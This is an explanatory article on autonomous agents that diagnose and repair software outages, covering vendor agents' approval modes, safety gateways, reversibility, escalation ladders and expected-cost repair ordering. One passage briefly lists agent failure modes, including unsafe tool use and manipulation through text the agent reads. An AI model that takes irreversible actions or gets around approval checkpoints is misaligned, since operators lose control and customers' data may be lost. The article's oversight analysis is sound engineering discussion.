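# Human oversight of autonomous agents that diagnose and repair software systems

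## What a diagnose-and-repair agent does

A repair agent is software that diagnoses a fault in another software system, selects a repair and applies it. Most repair agents today use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can write code and issue commands to other programs. They take over part of the job of the on-call engineer, who responds when a website, payment service or database fails.

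Part of the demand for such agents comes from AI itself. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running), that engineering organisations now aim to quadruple the number of code changes they produce. They argue that engineers working by hand will not keep up with the additional failures these changes bring.

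For example, an online shop's checkout service might start returning errors to customers who try to pay. The service may have a memory leak, which means it keeps taking up memory without releasing it and eventually runs out. That afternoon's software release may contain a mistake, or the order database may be corrupted. The agent uses the evidence to assign a probability to each possible cause, and it has one repair for each cause.

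| Cause | Probability | Repair that fixes it | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 60% | Restart the service | 2 |
| Faulty release | 30% | Roll back to the previous release | 10 |
| Corrupted database | 10% | Restore the database from backup | 180 |

The losses are measured in minutes of outage or their equivalent. For example, a restore can lose orders placed after the last backup, and someone has to convert that loss into minutes. All the numbers are made up. The case also assumes that exactly one of the causes is present and that each repair fixes only its own cause. This is simpler than real life, where a rollback normally also restarts the program and so would clear a memory leak, at least for a while.

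### The repair loop

The loop begins with detection, usually by an alert rule that notifies the on-call engineer or starts the agent when, for example, more than a set share of checkout requests fail. Engineers tend to write such rules after an outage, so the rules work best on kinds of failure that have happened before. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system meant to catch failures that the rules miss. It reads support tickets, forum posts and social media, groups complaints that seem related, and files an outage report. Detection can also produce false alarms. A feature launch can look like a failure on a graph, and an agent that starts from a false alarm searches for the cause of a fault that does not exist.

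Next the agent gathers evidence. It reads metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use), logs (the lines a program writes as it runs), traces (the path of one request through many services) and the record of recent changes. Google gives one of its tools, AI Alert, about two minutes to query such sources in parallel before a person sees the alert. Choosing the right queries also matters. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), introduces the field with a worked incident in which the agent first looks up recent changes and then makes a few queries that would distinguish between possible causes. For the checkout service, memory use that has climbed for days points to a leak, errors that began the minute the new release went live point to the release, and messages about unreadable records point to the database.

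The agent uses the evidence to form a diagnosis, which consists of a claim about what is causing the fault and any confidence it assigns to that claim. AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to production alerts, runs several investigations in parallel and forms and tests hypotheses, guided by examples of how human experts investigated similar incidents. In the checkout case, the diagnosis is the 60/30/10 split. Real output can be less informative. Google's hypothesis tool for on-call engineers is meant to supply a single credible lead, and an engineer who saw only "memory leak" would not learn that the agent had given other causes a 40% chance.

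The agent must specify a repair exactly. To roll back a release, for example, it must name the program and the version to return to. When Google grades its agents, it counts a mitigation as correct only if these details match the record verified by human experts. The choice of repair also depends on more than the diagnosis. A restart takes so little effort that the checkout agent might sensibly try one first, even if it thought the release was somewhat more likely to be at fault.

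The agent then changes the live system. Some designs put a checkpoint here, where the agent must stop until a person has reviewed and decided, while others let it go ahead. In either case, AI Operator has no direct access to the underlying tools and sends its requests through a separate safety gateway.

After making a repair, the agent verifies that the fault is gone and nothing else broke. The agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, writes this check into the repair plan beforehand, along with the steps for reverting the change. AI Operator waits for a predefined period and then checks whether the alert has cleared. If it has, the loop ends. If not, AI Operator investigates again and works out a new mitigation. The failed attempt provides evidence for the new investigation. Under the rules of the example, a checkout service that still returns errors after a restart does not have a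 memory leak.

The agent's remaining option is to escalate, handing the case to a person instead of acting. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator escalates when it cannot identify the root cause or when the situation falls outside its safe operating boundaries. It also posts its full investigation history so that the engineer does not have to start from scratch. Neither condition covers the case where the agent is confident about the wrong cause.

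### Mitigation and root-cause repair

A mitigation restores service but may leave the cause of the fault in place, while a root-cause repair removes the cause. Restarting the checkout service is a mitigation, because it frees the program's memory but the program then begins to leak again. The root-cause repair is to fix the code that fails to release the memory.

The other two repairs in the example are also mitigations, though less obviously. A rollback gets customers paying again, but the mistake is still in the source code and will return with the next release unless a developer removes it. A restore brings back good data but doesn't remove whatever damaged it. So where the table above lists a repair that "fixes" a cause, the repair only stops the errors.

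A rollback requires less knowledge than a patch. An agent can roll back a release once it knows that the release caused the problem, but to write a patch, meaning a change to the source code, it has to know which of what may be several hundred changed lines is at fault. This is why on-call engineers generally mitigate the problem first and look for the underlying defect once the delay no longer harms customers.

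A restart or a rollback changes the running service as soon as the agent acts, while a patch usually goes through the same steps as any code a developer writes. In a walkthrough by AWS, the company's operations agent diagnoses the fault and passes its plan to Kiro CLI, a coding agent that runs unattended. Kiro CLI edits the code, saves the edit on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main code. A developer reviews the proposal, and the deployment pipeline puts the change into service only after approval. Software teams were reviewing each other's pull requests long before agents wrote any, so this checkpoint already existed.

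That separation may not last. When developers merge dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version also removes the bug fixes and security patches that arrived in between. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. They propose relying partly on feature flags, which can turn off one piece of a program without touching the rest, and partly on AI that writes and deploys a targeted patch during the incident. They say Google's engineers must adopt this "fix-forward" approach, but they report no results from its use. If it spreads, patches will have to be produced under the time pressure of an outage, and a developer's unhurried review of the pull request is the obvious step to cut.

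### From runbooks to language models

The loop is much older than language models. Operations teams have long kept runbooks, which are written procedures for known failures, and scripted the most routine ones. A script might restart any service whose memory use passes 90%. Microsoft says such scripts run the same action whatever the context, while its own agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. The rigidity of scripts is useful because engineers can read a script and know what it will do. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*, a blog post that accompanies the Google white paper, states as a principle that automation that already works without AI does not need replacing.

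In 2001 IBM began an initiative called autonomic computing to develop computer systems that manage themselves. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and blood pressure without conscious effort. IBM wanted systems to configure, optimise, protect and heal themselves, where healing meant finding and correcting faults automatically. Human operators would write the policies that guide the system instead of controlling it directly. IBM also defined five levels of management, from manual to fully self-managing, much as Google now grades its agents by autonomy level.

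The standard design for such a system is a cycle of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Sensors collect data on the system, the analysis step diagnoses the problem from their readings, the planner chooses a response that follows the policies, and effectors carry it out. Modern repair agents use much the same loop. The cycle has no separate verification step, so the repair is checked in the next round of monitoring.

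Bilal and colleagues place language-model agents in this lineage, as a return to IBM's goal with new tools. The older systems had no way to use the tickets, manuals, handover notes and messages attached to code changes that contain much of what an engineer needs during an incident. A language model can work with all of these. It can also choose its next query based on the last answer, whereas a script follows a fixed order.

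They also list new kinds of failure, including incorrect diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe use of tools and manipulation of the agent through the text it reads. Incorrect diagnoses are hardly new, since the script that restarts everything above 90% memory makes one whenever the memory use is legitimate. But a script's mistakes follow from a written rule that people can inspect, while a language model can go wrong in ways that nobody wrote down beforehand. Malesevic and Heiser also acknowledge that today's AI-based systems are "not always deterministic", so the same incident may not produce the same response twice.

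Bilal and colleagues searched the literature on this newer generation up to 28 August 2026 and assembled 185 records, covering networks as well as cloud services. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose. The evidence was much less complete for agents that change configurations or run the whole loop, which are the agents that can do damage.

### What is in use in late 2026

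Google, AWS and Microsoft all have repair agents in service, and they differ in whether the agent acts alone by default.

Google uses AI Operator on its own systems, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that it has handled thousands of incidents. A human engineer must accept the proposed mitigation for critical operations, while the agent carries it out by itself for minor incidents. They do not say how many incidents were of each kind. Google also keeps tools that only diagnose the problem and leave the repair to a person. In an A/B test of this approach, giving on-call engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

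According to AWS's user guide *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent begins an investigation automatically when a monitoring or ticketing tool reports an incident, determines a root cause and proposes a mitigation plan. Investigating requires it to read settings, metrics and logs, so AWS lists granting only read-only permissions as a best practice for customers who write their own access policies. AWS added the ability to carry out mitigation plans on 25 August 2026. This feature is off until the customer registers a role for the agent, which limits what the agent may ever do, and turns on a setting. An operator must then approve every change, and AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, the set of permissions behind the feature, also describes changes as "operator-approved". The agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves.

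In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, published within days of the release, Takayama (2026) described two trials on a demonstration system. In one, Takayama deleted the rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan but could not execute it because the necessary action was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the other, the fault was in a network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route and the application recovered.

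AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent and announced its general availability at its 2026 re:Invent conference, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. The AWS product page now also lists reviewing code changes before deployment among the agent's duties. The approval rules described above date from August, before the name change.

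Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which it proposes an action and waits for approval, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft describes Review as the default for new agents, but lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which customers write to set out how the agent should handle particular incidents. The agent-wide setting applies only to plans that have no mode of their own. A customer who writes a plan and leaves its mode unchanged would therefore get an agent that could, for example, restart a checkout service without asking, provided it has the permissions to do so. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

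In Review mode, a typical request resembles the checkout case. A service is slow because of high memory use, so the agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. The approve and deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post to a Teams channel without approval unless the customer has added separate controls.

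## What makes a repair cheap or costly

Before a restart, Azure SRE Agent warns of downtime, which is the easiest cost of a repair to estimate. The table below lists six costs and compares two repairs of the checkout service.

| Cost | Restarting the service | Restoring the database from backup |
|---|---|---|
| Time to run | Under a minute | Possibly hours |
| Service lost meanwhile | Customers cannot pay | Customers cannot pay, and staff cannot look up orders |
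| Blast radius (how much of the system the repair can affect, including healthy parts) | One program | Every program that uses the database |
| Irreversibility | The contents of memory disappear, usually without harm | Orders placed since the backup disappear, unless someone copied them first |
| Evidence destroyed | The memory contents that would show what was leaking | The damaged records that would show what damaged them |
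| Later cost of a cause left in place | The leak starts again | Whatever damaged the data may damage it again |

Reducing one of these factors often increases another. An engineer who saves a copy of the program's memory before restarting it preserves the evidence, but customers wait longer to pay. The figures of 2, 10 and 180 minutes in the earlier example combine all six factors into one number per repair, and someone has to estimate that number before an agent can use it.

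### Cheap to carry out, cheap if wrong

The effort a repair takes is a poor predictor of the damage it does when the diagnosis is wrong. One short command can delete a database. A rollback takes longer, but engineers can deploy the release again if it turns out not to have caused the problem.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, compared a reversible and an irreversible repair on an e-mail server with 10,000 accounts. Their storage system kept snapshots, which are copies of all the data at a given moment, and could restore an old one in about 8 seconds. Doing so erased every later snapshot, so an operator who had picked the wrong one could not go back. Brown and Patterson therefore wrote a procedure that first saves the current state and then copies the old snapshot into place, which took 590 seconds. Both methods leave the server in the same state, and the only benefit of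 the extra ten minutes is that the repair can be undone. An agent that tried to minimise downtime would choose the 8-second method, even if it had little confidence in its diagnosis.

Copying files took most of the ten minutes. Brown and Patterson expected a storage system with better controls to make the reversible version about as fast as the other, so the time that reversibility adds depends partly on the tools a company has bought.

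### The escalation ladder

Repair systems commonly keep costs down by trying the cheapest repair first, checking whether the fault is gone, and moving to the next cheapest if it is not. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) describes a version that restarts the smallest possible set of components first. The last step is usually to escalate to a person.

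Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, built such a ladder for eBid, an auction site modelled on eBay. They divided the program into small components, such as one for placing bids and one for searching, and added a way to restart each component while the rest kept running, which they called a microreboot. When a request failed, their recovery manager added a point to every component the request had passed through and restarted those whose scores crossed a threshold. If users still saw errors, it tried the next rung. With 500 simulated customers using the site, the average recovery times were as follows.

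| What restarts | Time |
|---|---|
| One component, or a group that has to restart together | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds |
| The web component, which builds the pages | 1.0 seconds |
| The whole application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process that runs the application | 19.1 seconds |

Above these rungs, the recovery manager rebooted the operating system and finally notified a human administrator.

The researchers then introduced three faults, one every ten minutes, and compared the first rung, a microreboot, with a restart of the server process. On average, 3,917 requests failed per process restart and 78 per microreboot. Microreboots caused fewer failures partly because they were faster, and partly because customers could keep browsing and bidding as long as they avoided the faulty component, whereas a process restart took the whole site down.

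Frequent misdiagnosis is tolerable when a repair makes so few requests fail. At 78 failed requests per microreboot, fifty microreboots make 3,900 requests fail, slightly fewer than one process restart. The recovery manager could carry out 49 pointless microreboots for every useful one, a false alarm rate of 98%, and customers would be no worse off than with process restarts and perfect detection. Waiting for a better diagnosis could even make more requests fail than guessing, since a fault in the most heavily used component made 102 requests fail in the first second of waiting.

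The calculation assumes that the only harm from a mistaken microreboot is the requests that fail while it runs. To make that true, Candea and colleagues had to rebuild the application so that its components kept all important data in separate stores. They also describe ways the assumption can fail. For example, if one component restarts halfway through updating data it shares with another, the second may carry on with inconsistent data. Restarting the whole process would have cleared both components.

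Restarting components, or microrebooting, cured 19 of the 26 kinds of fault that Candea and colleagues tried, although some of these also needed work on the data. Suppose a fault swaps the identities of two users. A restart may get the site serving requests again, but someone still has to correct the database by hand. Candea and colleagues call getting the site running again "resuscitation" and reserve "recovery" for a system whose data are also right. They could find no systematic study of what goes wrong in such systems, so they chose the faults on advice from engineers in industry. The 19 out of 26 is therefore not a measure of how often microrebooting would work in practice.

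Microsoft's Autopilot used a coarser ladder to manage data centres with tens of thousands of computers. As Isard (2007), in *Autopilot*, explains, programs called watchdogs test each computer, and any error they report puts the computer in a failure state. Autopilot then picks one of four actions:

- **DoNothing** leaves the computer alone, in the hope that the fault was a passing one.
- **Reboot** restarts the computer.
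- **ReImage** reformats its disks and reinstalls the operating system.
- **Replace** marks it for removal by technicians, who tour the data centre every week or two.

The choice of repair depends on the error and the computer's recent repair history. A computer that has run for weeks without trouble may get DoNothing after a single application fault, while repeated errors in a short time lead to more drastic repairs. A fatal disk error leads directly to Replace, because rebooting can't fix a disk. After a repair, the computer goes on probation and returns to service only if it stays free of errors for long enough.

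Autopilot never diagnoses which program on a computer is at fault. It can safely wipe the whole machine, a repair called ReImage, because Microsoft designed the applications to keep copies of vital data elsewhere and to continue, perhaps more slowly, even if half of their computers failed. One ReImage therefore affects only a single replaceable computer. Wiping many at once is dangerous, and a faulty watchdog could trigger this by reporting errors on every computer in a cluster. Autopilot therefore limits how many computers can be under repair at the same time.

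This arrangement worked for web search but needed changes for applications that store data that must survive. A ReImage destroys one copy of that data, so the same command does more harm there than it did for web search. Isard reports that such applications needed more control over the pace of ReImage repairs, and perhaps a chance to copy data off the healthy disks first.

In both systems, engineers had made the early repair steps less disruptive long before any fault occurred, by moving data out of the components or keeping spare copies. When a company adds a repair agent to an older system, even the first repair step may lose data.

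### Undo and compensation

Brown and Patterson wanted operators to be able to reverse a mistake without losing the work users had done since, which an ordinary restore would discard. Their process has three steps. "Rewind" returns the whole system to a snapshot from before the damage. In "repair", the operator changes whatever caused the problem. "Replay" then reruns the requests users have made since the snapshot on the repaired system.

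Replay works because a separate program between the users and the e-mail server records each request before the server handles it. The program records what the user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, but not what the server did in response. If a badly configured spam filter threw away good mail, the operator can rewind the server, correct the filter and replay the deliveries so that the mail arrives. With a similar log, the checkout service could replay its customers' orders after a restore and avoid much of the 180-minute loss.

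The log took up little space. Brown and Patterson estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of requests for 10,000 users. The larger drawback was the time a repair took. Replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at peak load, so half an hour of traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay, in addition to the ten-minute rewind. Until replay finished, new mail had to wait, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them.

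Undo becomes harder once people outside the system have seen the result of the mistake. If a user has already read a message that the corrected filter would block, the message may vanish on replay. Brown and Patterson's system then puts a note in the mailbox to apologise and explain. This is a compensating action, which makes up for an effect that the system cannot erase. They also delayed the final notice telling a sender that a message has failed, typically by four hours, so that an operator had time to fix the server and deliver the message. Once the notice has gone out, the system does not deliver the message on replay, because the sender may already have responded to the failure in another way. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend e-mail that had left for the internet.

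Agents built on language models raise the same problem in a new form, since nobody knows in advance which actions they will take or in what order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) proposes a layer of ordinary software that logs every action an agent takes through its tools. The software also keeps a list that pairs actions with the ones that compensate for them, such as booking a flight and cancelling it. When an action fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for each completed action, handling later actions before the earlier ones they depended on.

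In one test of RAC, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers made the third booking fail. The agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. With RAC it succeeded in two of three runs, while an agent built on the same framework without RAC failed all three. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model, the version with RAC also failed all three. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and the tests covered travel, scheduling and customer service, not software repair.

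RAC's most serious weakness for a repair agent is that it assumes an action with no known compensation had no side effects. This is sensible for a query that only reads data, but RAC would treat deleting a database without a backup the same way, because that has no compensating action either. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification. A more cautious design would have the tool's developer mark which actions are harmless, and would treat every other action without a compensation as irreversible.

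An action that can be undone at first may become irreversible with time. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes meeting times from participants' calendars and then sends invitations. If the calendar data turn out to be stale, the agent's software can roll back the first step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out and may refer to a time that is no longer on the list. The paper's recovery system, also called DART, checks whether later steps have already used the failed step's output. If they have, it reruns the whole task instead of rolling back only part of it. People must specify beforehand which steps depend on each other and which effects cannot be reversed.

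Software releases can also become harder to undo over time. Suppose the checkout release also changed the service's format for storing orders. Engineers can roll it back without loss in the first minute, but by evening the database holds thousands of orders that the old version may not be able to read.

### When a cheap repair is costly

A restart is the standard example of a repair that does little harm, but how much harm it does depends on what the program has in memory. Some programs run faster by holding data in memory before writing it to disk, and a sudden restart loses whatever they have not yet written. A database can recover by cancelling unfinished transactions and returning to its last consistent state, but it cannot undo actions in other systems. If the checkout service has charged a customer's card but not yet recorded the order, the database can cancel its part of the transaction,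 but the customer is still charged.

A repair can also erase customers' session data. In the eBid experiment, a process restart erased the record of who was logged in and what they had selected, so some requests kept failing after the restart had finished. Candea and colleagues could prevent this by keeping the record on separate machines, but this raised the average response time from about 15 to 28 milliseconds.

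Draining traffic means telling the load balancer, which distributes requests among groups of servers, to stop sending requests to one group. It takes seconds and is easy to reverse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that it may be low-risk in normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. The diverted requests go to healthy servers, which are therefore part of the blast radius.

Candea and colleagues doubled the normal number of users and restarted one server in clusters of different sizes, sending its requests to the others. They counted the requests that took more than eight seconds, a common threshold for people giving up on a website. There were 9 such requests with eight servers and 3,227 with two. With eight, each of the seven remaining servers had to take on about 14% more work, but with two, the remaining server had to do twice as much. If an agent's list of repairs gave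 a fixed estimate of the disruption from "drain", it would be badly wrong for one of the two clusters.

Google assesses the risk of an action when it is requested. Its safety gateway checks for enough spare capacity before allowing a drain. Google also requires any system that agents use to offer a dry run, which predicts the outcome and blast radius without changing anything.

A rollback's hidden drawback is that it also removes unrelated fixes, the Intervening Pull Request Problem described earlier. The loss grows with the number of changes between the two versions, and faster coding increases that number. Suppose the faulty checkout release also closed a hole through which attackers could read card numbers. A rollback ends the outage in minutes but reopens the hole. Engineers can reverse the rollback the next day, but they cannot recover any card numbers stolen overnight. The 10-minute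 estimate for a rollback assumed that the release contained nothing else of value.

Turning off a feature flag avoids most of this problem, but a developer must have added the flag before the fault appeared. A new patch written during the incident also keeps the other changes, but unlike the old version, it has never run in service.

The later consequences of leaving a cause in place are the easiest to overlook, because they never appear during the incident in which the agent chooses a repair. Candea and colleagues reported in 2004 that some of the largest American financial companies restarted their servers every day to recover leaked memory and other resources. Scheduled restarts let a company choose a quiet hour and avoid a crash in a busy one. In their half-hour test with two leaking components, restarting components one by one whenever memory ran low caused 1,383 requests to fail, compared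 with 11,915 for restarting the whole process.

If the checkout service restarts every night and each restart takes 2 minutes, six months of restarts add up to about 360 minutes, twice as long as the database restore. The harm is probably less than this total suggests, because few people shop at night, but no single restart seems disruptive enough to justify looking for the memory leak. If the leak grows with traffic, a nightly restart may not be enough on a day of heavy sales, and the service could run out of memory in the afternoon.

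Each of these restarts would pass a check that tests only whether the alert has cleared. To notice the pattern, an agent has to keep a history across incidents. Candea and colleagues' recovery manager notified a person when the same failures kept recurring, even if restarts were curing them. Their memory-recovery program recorded how much memory each component released when it restarted, and used this record to decide which component to restart first the next time. A developer could use the same record to find the leak.

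## Choosing a repair when the diagnosis is uncertain

An agent usually has to choose a repair before anyone knows the cause. *Deoxys* (2024), a paper on repairing unhealthy computers in a large cloud, notes that root cause analysis can take several hours or even days, which is too long to leave customers waiting. The agent therefore has to act on probabilities, such as the 60/30/10 split for the checkout service.

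### Expected cost

To compare repairs in the checkout case, the agent needs to know how long recovery would take for every pair of first repair and cause. If the first repair doesn't match the cause, the agent spends time on it and then has to try another. The table below gives the total time in minutes for each pair, assuming the agent tries the remaining repairs from quickest to slowest until the service recovers.

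| First repair | Memory leak (60%) | Faulty release (30%) | Corrupted database (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 2 | 12 | 192 | 24 |
| Roll back | 12 | 10 | 192 | 29.4 |
| Restore | 182 | 192 | 180 | 184.8 |

The expected cost of each row is the average of its entries, weighted by the probabilities of the causes. The first row has a shorter calculation. The agent always runs the restart, has a 40% chance of also needing the rollback, and a 10% chance of also needing the restore, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 180 = 24.

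Most of those 24 minutes are unavoidable, because even an agent that knew the cause would need 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 180 = 22.2 minutes on average. Not knowing the cause adds 1.8 minutes if the agent restarts first and 162.6 minutes if it restores first.

The best first repair may not be the one that fixes the most likely cause. If the probabilities were 40% for the leak, 50% for the release and 10% for the database, starting with a restart would take 26 minutes on average, and starting with a rollback would take 29.

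### The ordering rule

The number of possible orders grows from six for three repairs to more than three million for ten, so comparing every order soon becomes impractical. A simple alternative is to divide each repair's probability of success by its cost and try the repairs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

To see why, take two repairs, A and B, that are next to each other in the order. They succeed with probabilities p(A) and p(B) and take times t(A) and t(B). If A goes first, the agent skips B whenever A works, which saves p(A) × t(B) on average. If B goes first, the agent saves p(B) × t(A). Swapping the two doesn't change the average time spent on the other repairs. A should therefore go first if p(A) × t(B) is larger than p(B) × t(A), or equivalently if p(A)/t(A) is larger than p(B)/t(B). Any order that breaks this rule contains a neighbouring pair that the agent could swap to save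 time, so the best order follows the rule.

For the checkout service, the ratios are 0.6/2 = 0.3 for the restart, 0.3/10 = 0.03 for the rollback and 0.1/180 = 0.0006 for the restore. They are so far apart that the order hardly depends on the diagnosis. The rollback should go before the restart only if a faulty release is more than five times as likely as a leak, and the restore should go before the rollback only if a corrupted database is more than 18 times as likely as a faulty release. When each step takes many times longer than the one before, even poor estimates of the probabilities give the right order. This helps explain why the escalation ladders of Candea and colleagues and of Microsoft's Autopilot could work with so little diagnosis.

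The rule relies on the example's assumptions that there is one cause and that each repair fixes only the cause it targets. It also assumes that the agent knows immediately whether a repair worked, and that a failed repair takes time but otherwise leaves the system unchanged.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. For example, if the rollback also clears a leak, as it normally would, the only reason to try the restart first is to avoid the rollback. The restart takes 2 minutes and saves 10 if it works, so it is worth trying only if its chance of working is above 20%. Checking the result can also take time. If someone has to watch the service's memory for 10 minutes to know whether a restart has helped, the restart takes 12 minutes in all. If the result of a 10-minute rollback is obvious at once, the restart should then go first only if a leak is at least 1.2 times as likely as a faulty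 release.

The assumption that a failed repair leaves the system as it was is more dangerous to get wrong.

### When another test is worth running

The agent can also investigate further before attempting a repair. Suppose a test always identifies the cause but takes 5 minutes, during which customers cannot pay. Running the test and then making the right repair takes 5 + 22.2 = 27.2 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for restarting without the test. Knowing the cause saves only 1.8 minutes on average, so no test that takes longer than that is worth running. The restart is itself a better test because it takes 2 minutes, reveals whether there is a leak, and ends the outage 60% of the time.

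Now suppose that restarting the service while the database is corrupted makes the corruption worse and adds 100 minutes to the recovery. This happens 10% of the time, so the expected recovery time when restarting first rises from 24 to 34 minutes. An agent that compared only the three repairs would still restart first, because the expected time is now 39.4 minutes for rolling back first and still 184.8 for restoring first. But running the 5-minute test before choosing a repair lowers the expected time to 27.2 minutes. The test shortens the expected recovery time whenever the worsened corruption would add more than 32 minutes.

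A one-minute check that reveals only whether the database is corrupted would do even better, lowering the expected loss to 23.8 minutes. It could not distinguish a leak from a faulty release, but the agent mainly needs to know about the database because all the added damage occurs when it is corrupted.

This assumes the check is always right. Suppose it misses one in five corrupted databases and raises a false alarm for one in twenty healthy ones. The misses add about 2 minutes to the expected time, and the false alarms add about 8 because each leads to an unnecessary 180-minute restore. The total is then 34.1 minutes, so the agent might as well not run the check.

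Trying the quick repair first can also fail for reasons unrelated to corrupted databases. A restart may destroy evidence that the agent will need if the restart doesn't work. Delay can also make the problem worse, as when damaged records spread during the twelve minutes the agent spends on a restart and a rollback. Or a restart may seem to work because it stops the errors for an hour, and the agent may close the incident while the faulty release keeps charging customers the wrong amount. The agent therefore has to consider how an attempt could change the problem, as well as how long it would take.

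### Recovery as a sequence of decisions

So far the agent has chosen its order in advance. It could do better by reconsidering after each result. The standard mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

In a POMDP, the system is in one of several states, such as healthy, leaking memory or running a faulty release. The agent cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it whenever an action produces new evidence. An action can be a repair, a test, or a call to a human technician. Each action has a cost and may change the state. A policy assigns an action to every possible belief, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost until the system is healthy.

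The cost of the best policy follows a recursive formula. Let V(b) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the recovery from belief b. Then:

V(b) = the minimum over all actions of (expected cost of the action + average of V over the beliefs that could result from it)

Running a test leaves the fault in place for longer, which increases the first term. The test is worth running if it reduces the second term by more.

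For example, suppose a restart cures a memory leak only nine times out of ten. If the agent restarts the checkout service and the errors continue, the probability of a leak falls from 60% to about 13%, while the release rises from 30% to 65% and the database from 10% to 22%. A second restart would have a 12% chance of working and take 2 minutes, while a rollback would have a 65% chance and take 10. By the ordering rule, the rollback is slightly better. Designers of escalation ladders often set a fixed number of retries instead.

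*Automatic Model-Driven Recovery in Distributed Systems* (Joshi, Sanders and colleagues, 2005) began a line of work on using a model of the system to choose repairs. *Stochastic-Model-Driven Adaptation and Recovery in Distributed Systems* (Joshi, 2007) presented a POMDP framework that can choose at each step between gathering information and making a repair, and that minimises the cost of the whole sequence of actions. Joshi knew of no other recovery framework for distributed systems that did all this.

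POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly, except for tiny examples, so a practical controller has to approximate. An approximate controller may keep testing and repairing without ever finishing. To prevent this, Joshi, Sanders and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic Recovery Using Bounded Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved lower bounds on the cost of recovery. A controller that uses these bounds is guaranteed to stop. In simulations of an e-commerce system, it clearly outperformed a controller that used rules of thumb instead.

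### Learning from past repairs

A POMDP needs numbers for how often each fault occurs, how often each repair works and what each repair costs. Engineers can estimate these, or a program can learn them from experience. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomic Network Repair*, by Littman, Ravi and colleagues, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, to restore lost network connections efficiently. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery* (Zhu and Yuan, 2007) proposed it for recovering from computer errors.

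Such a program normally has to try every action, including the bad ones, in every situation. Shani and Meek, in *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies*, argue that data centre operators are unlikely to allow this. Their method uses only the logs of the existing hand-made controller to estimate a POMDP, then works out a better policy from it. As a safety check, they propose that before anyone uses the new policy, engineers run the old one on the estimated model and compare the predicted cost with the real cost in the logs. If the two differ by more than, say, 20%, the model is probably wrong.

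Shani and Meek tested the method on simulated computer failures, comparing it with the policy it was meant to improve, an escalation ladder that tried each repair up to three times. The learned POMDP policy had a 20% to 37% lower cost than the ladder. Simpler learning methods were less reliable. With eight kinds of fault and eight kinds of alert, a policy based only on the most recent alert had more than twice the ladder's cost.

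Shani and Meek's simulation left out the hardest part of the checkout case because it assumed that a repair can fix an error but never create a new one, and that faults do not spread between computers. Nothing in these assumptions would lead a learned policy to check the database before a restart.

Microsoft, by contrast, experimented on live systems. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a service that predicts which computers in the Azure cloud will soon fail and decides what to do about them. Each computer hosts several virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. Narya can move virtual machines to another host while they run, restart the host's operating system while preserving them, stop placing new ones on the host, or do nothing. It evaluates each action by counting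 how many times virtual machines are interrupted afterwards, including any it has moved elsewhere.

Before Narya, Microsoft handled every predicted failure the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the host, moved the existing ones it could, waited a week, forced off the rest and sent the host for repair. Under a fixed policy, engineers never find out whether another action would have worked better. Narya therefore runs A/B tests. For each type of alert, it assigns hosts to different actions with equal probability. Once one action has caused significantly fewer interruptions, Narya uses it for every host with that alert. Finding that action took a median of 29.5 days, and 140 days in one case. Two tests ended without a clear winner.

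Half the hosts in a two-way A/B test get the worse action until the test ends. To give fewer hosts the worse action, Narya can use a "bandit" method, which chooses an action more often as evidence grows that it is better, while still occasionally trying the alternatives. Levy and colleagues estimate that using bandits in place of the A/B tests running in February and March 2020 would have reduced interruptions by 14.4%.

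In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the failures it targeted by 26.2% compared with the old policy. Using the best of the tested actions from the start would have reduced them by 35.4%, so Narya achieved about three-quarters of that reduction. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that a successor, which the company began using in 2024, reduced reboots by over 36%.

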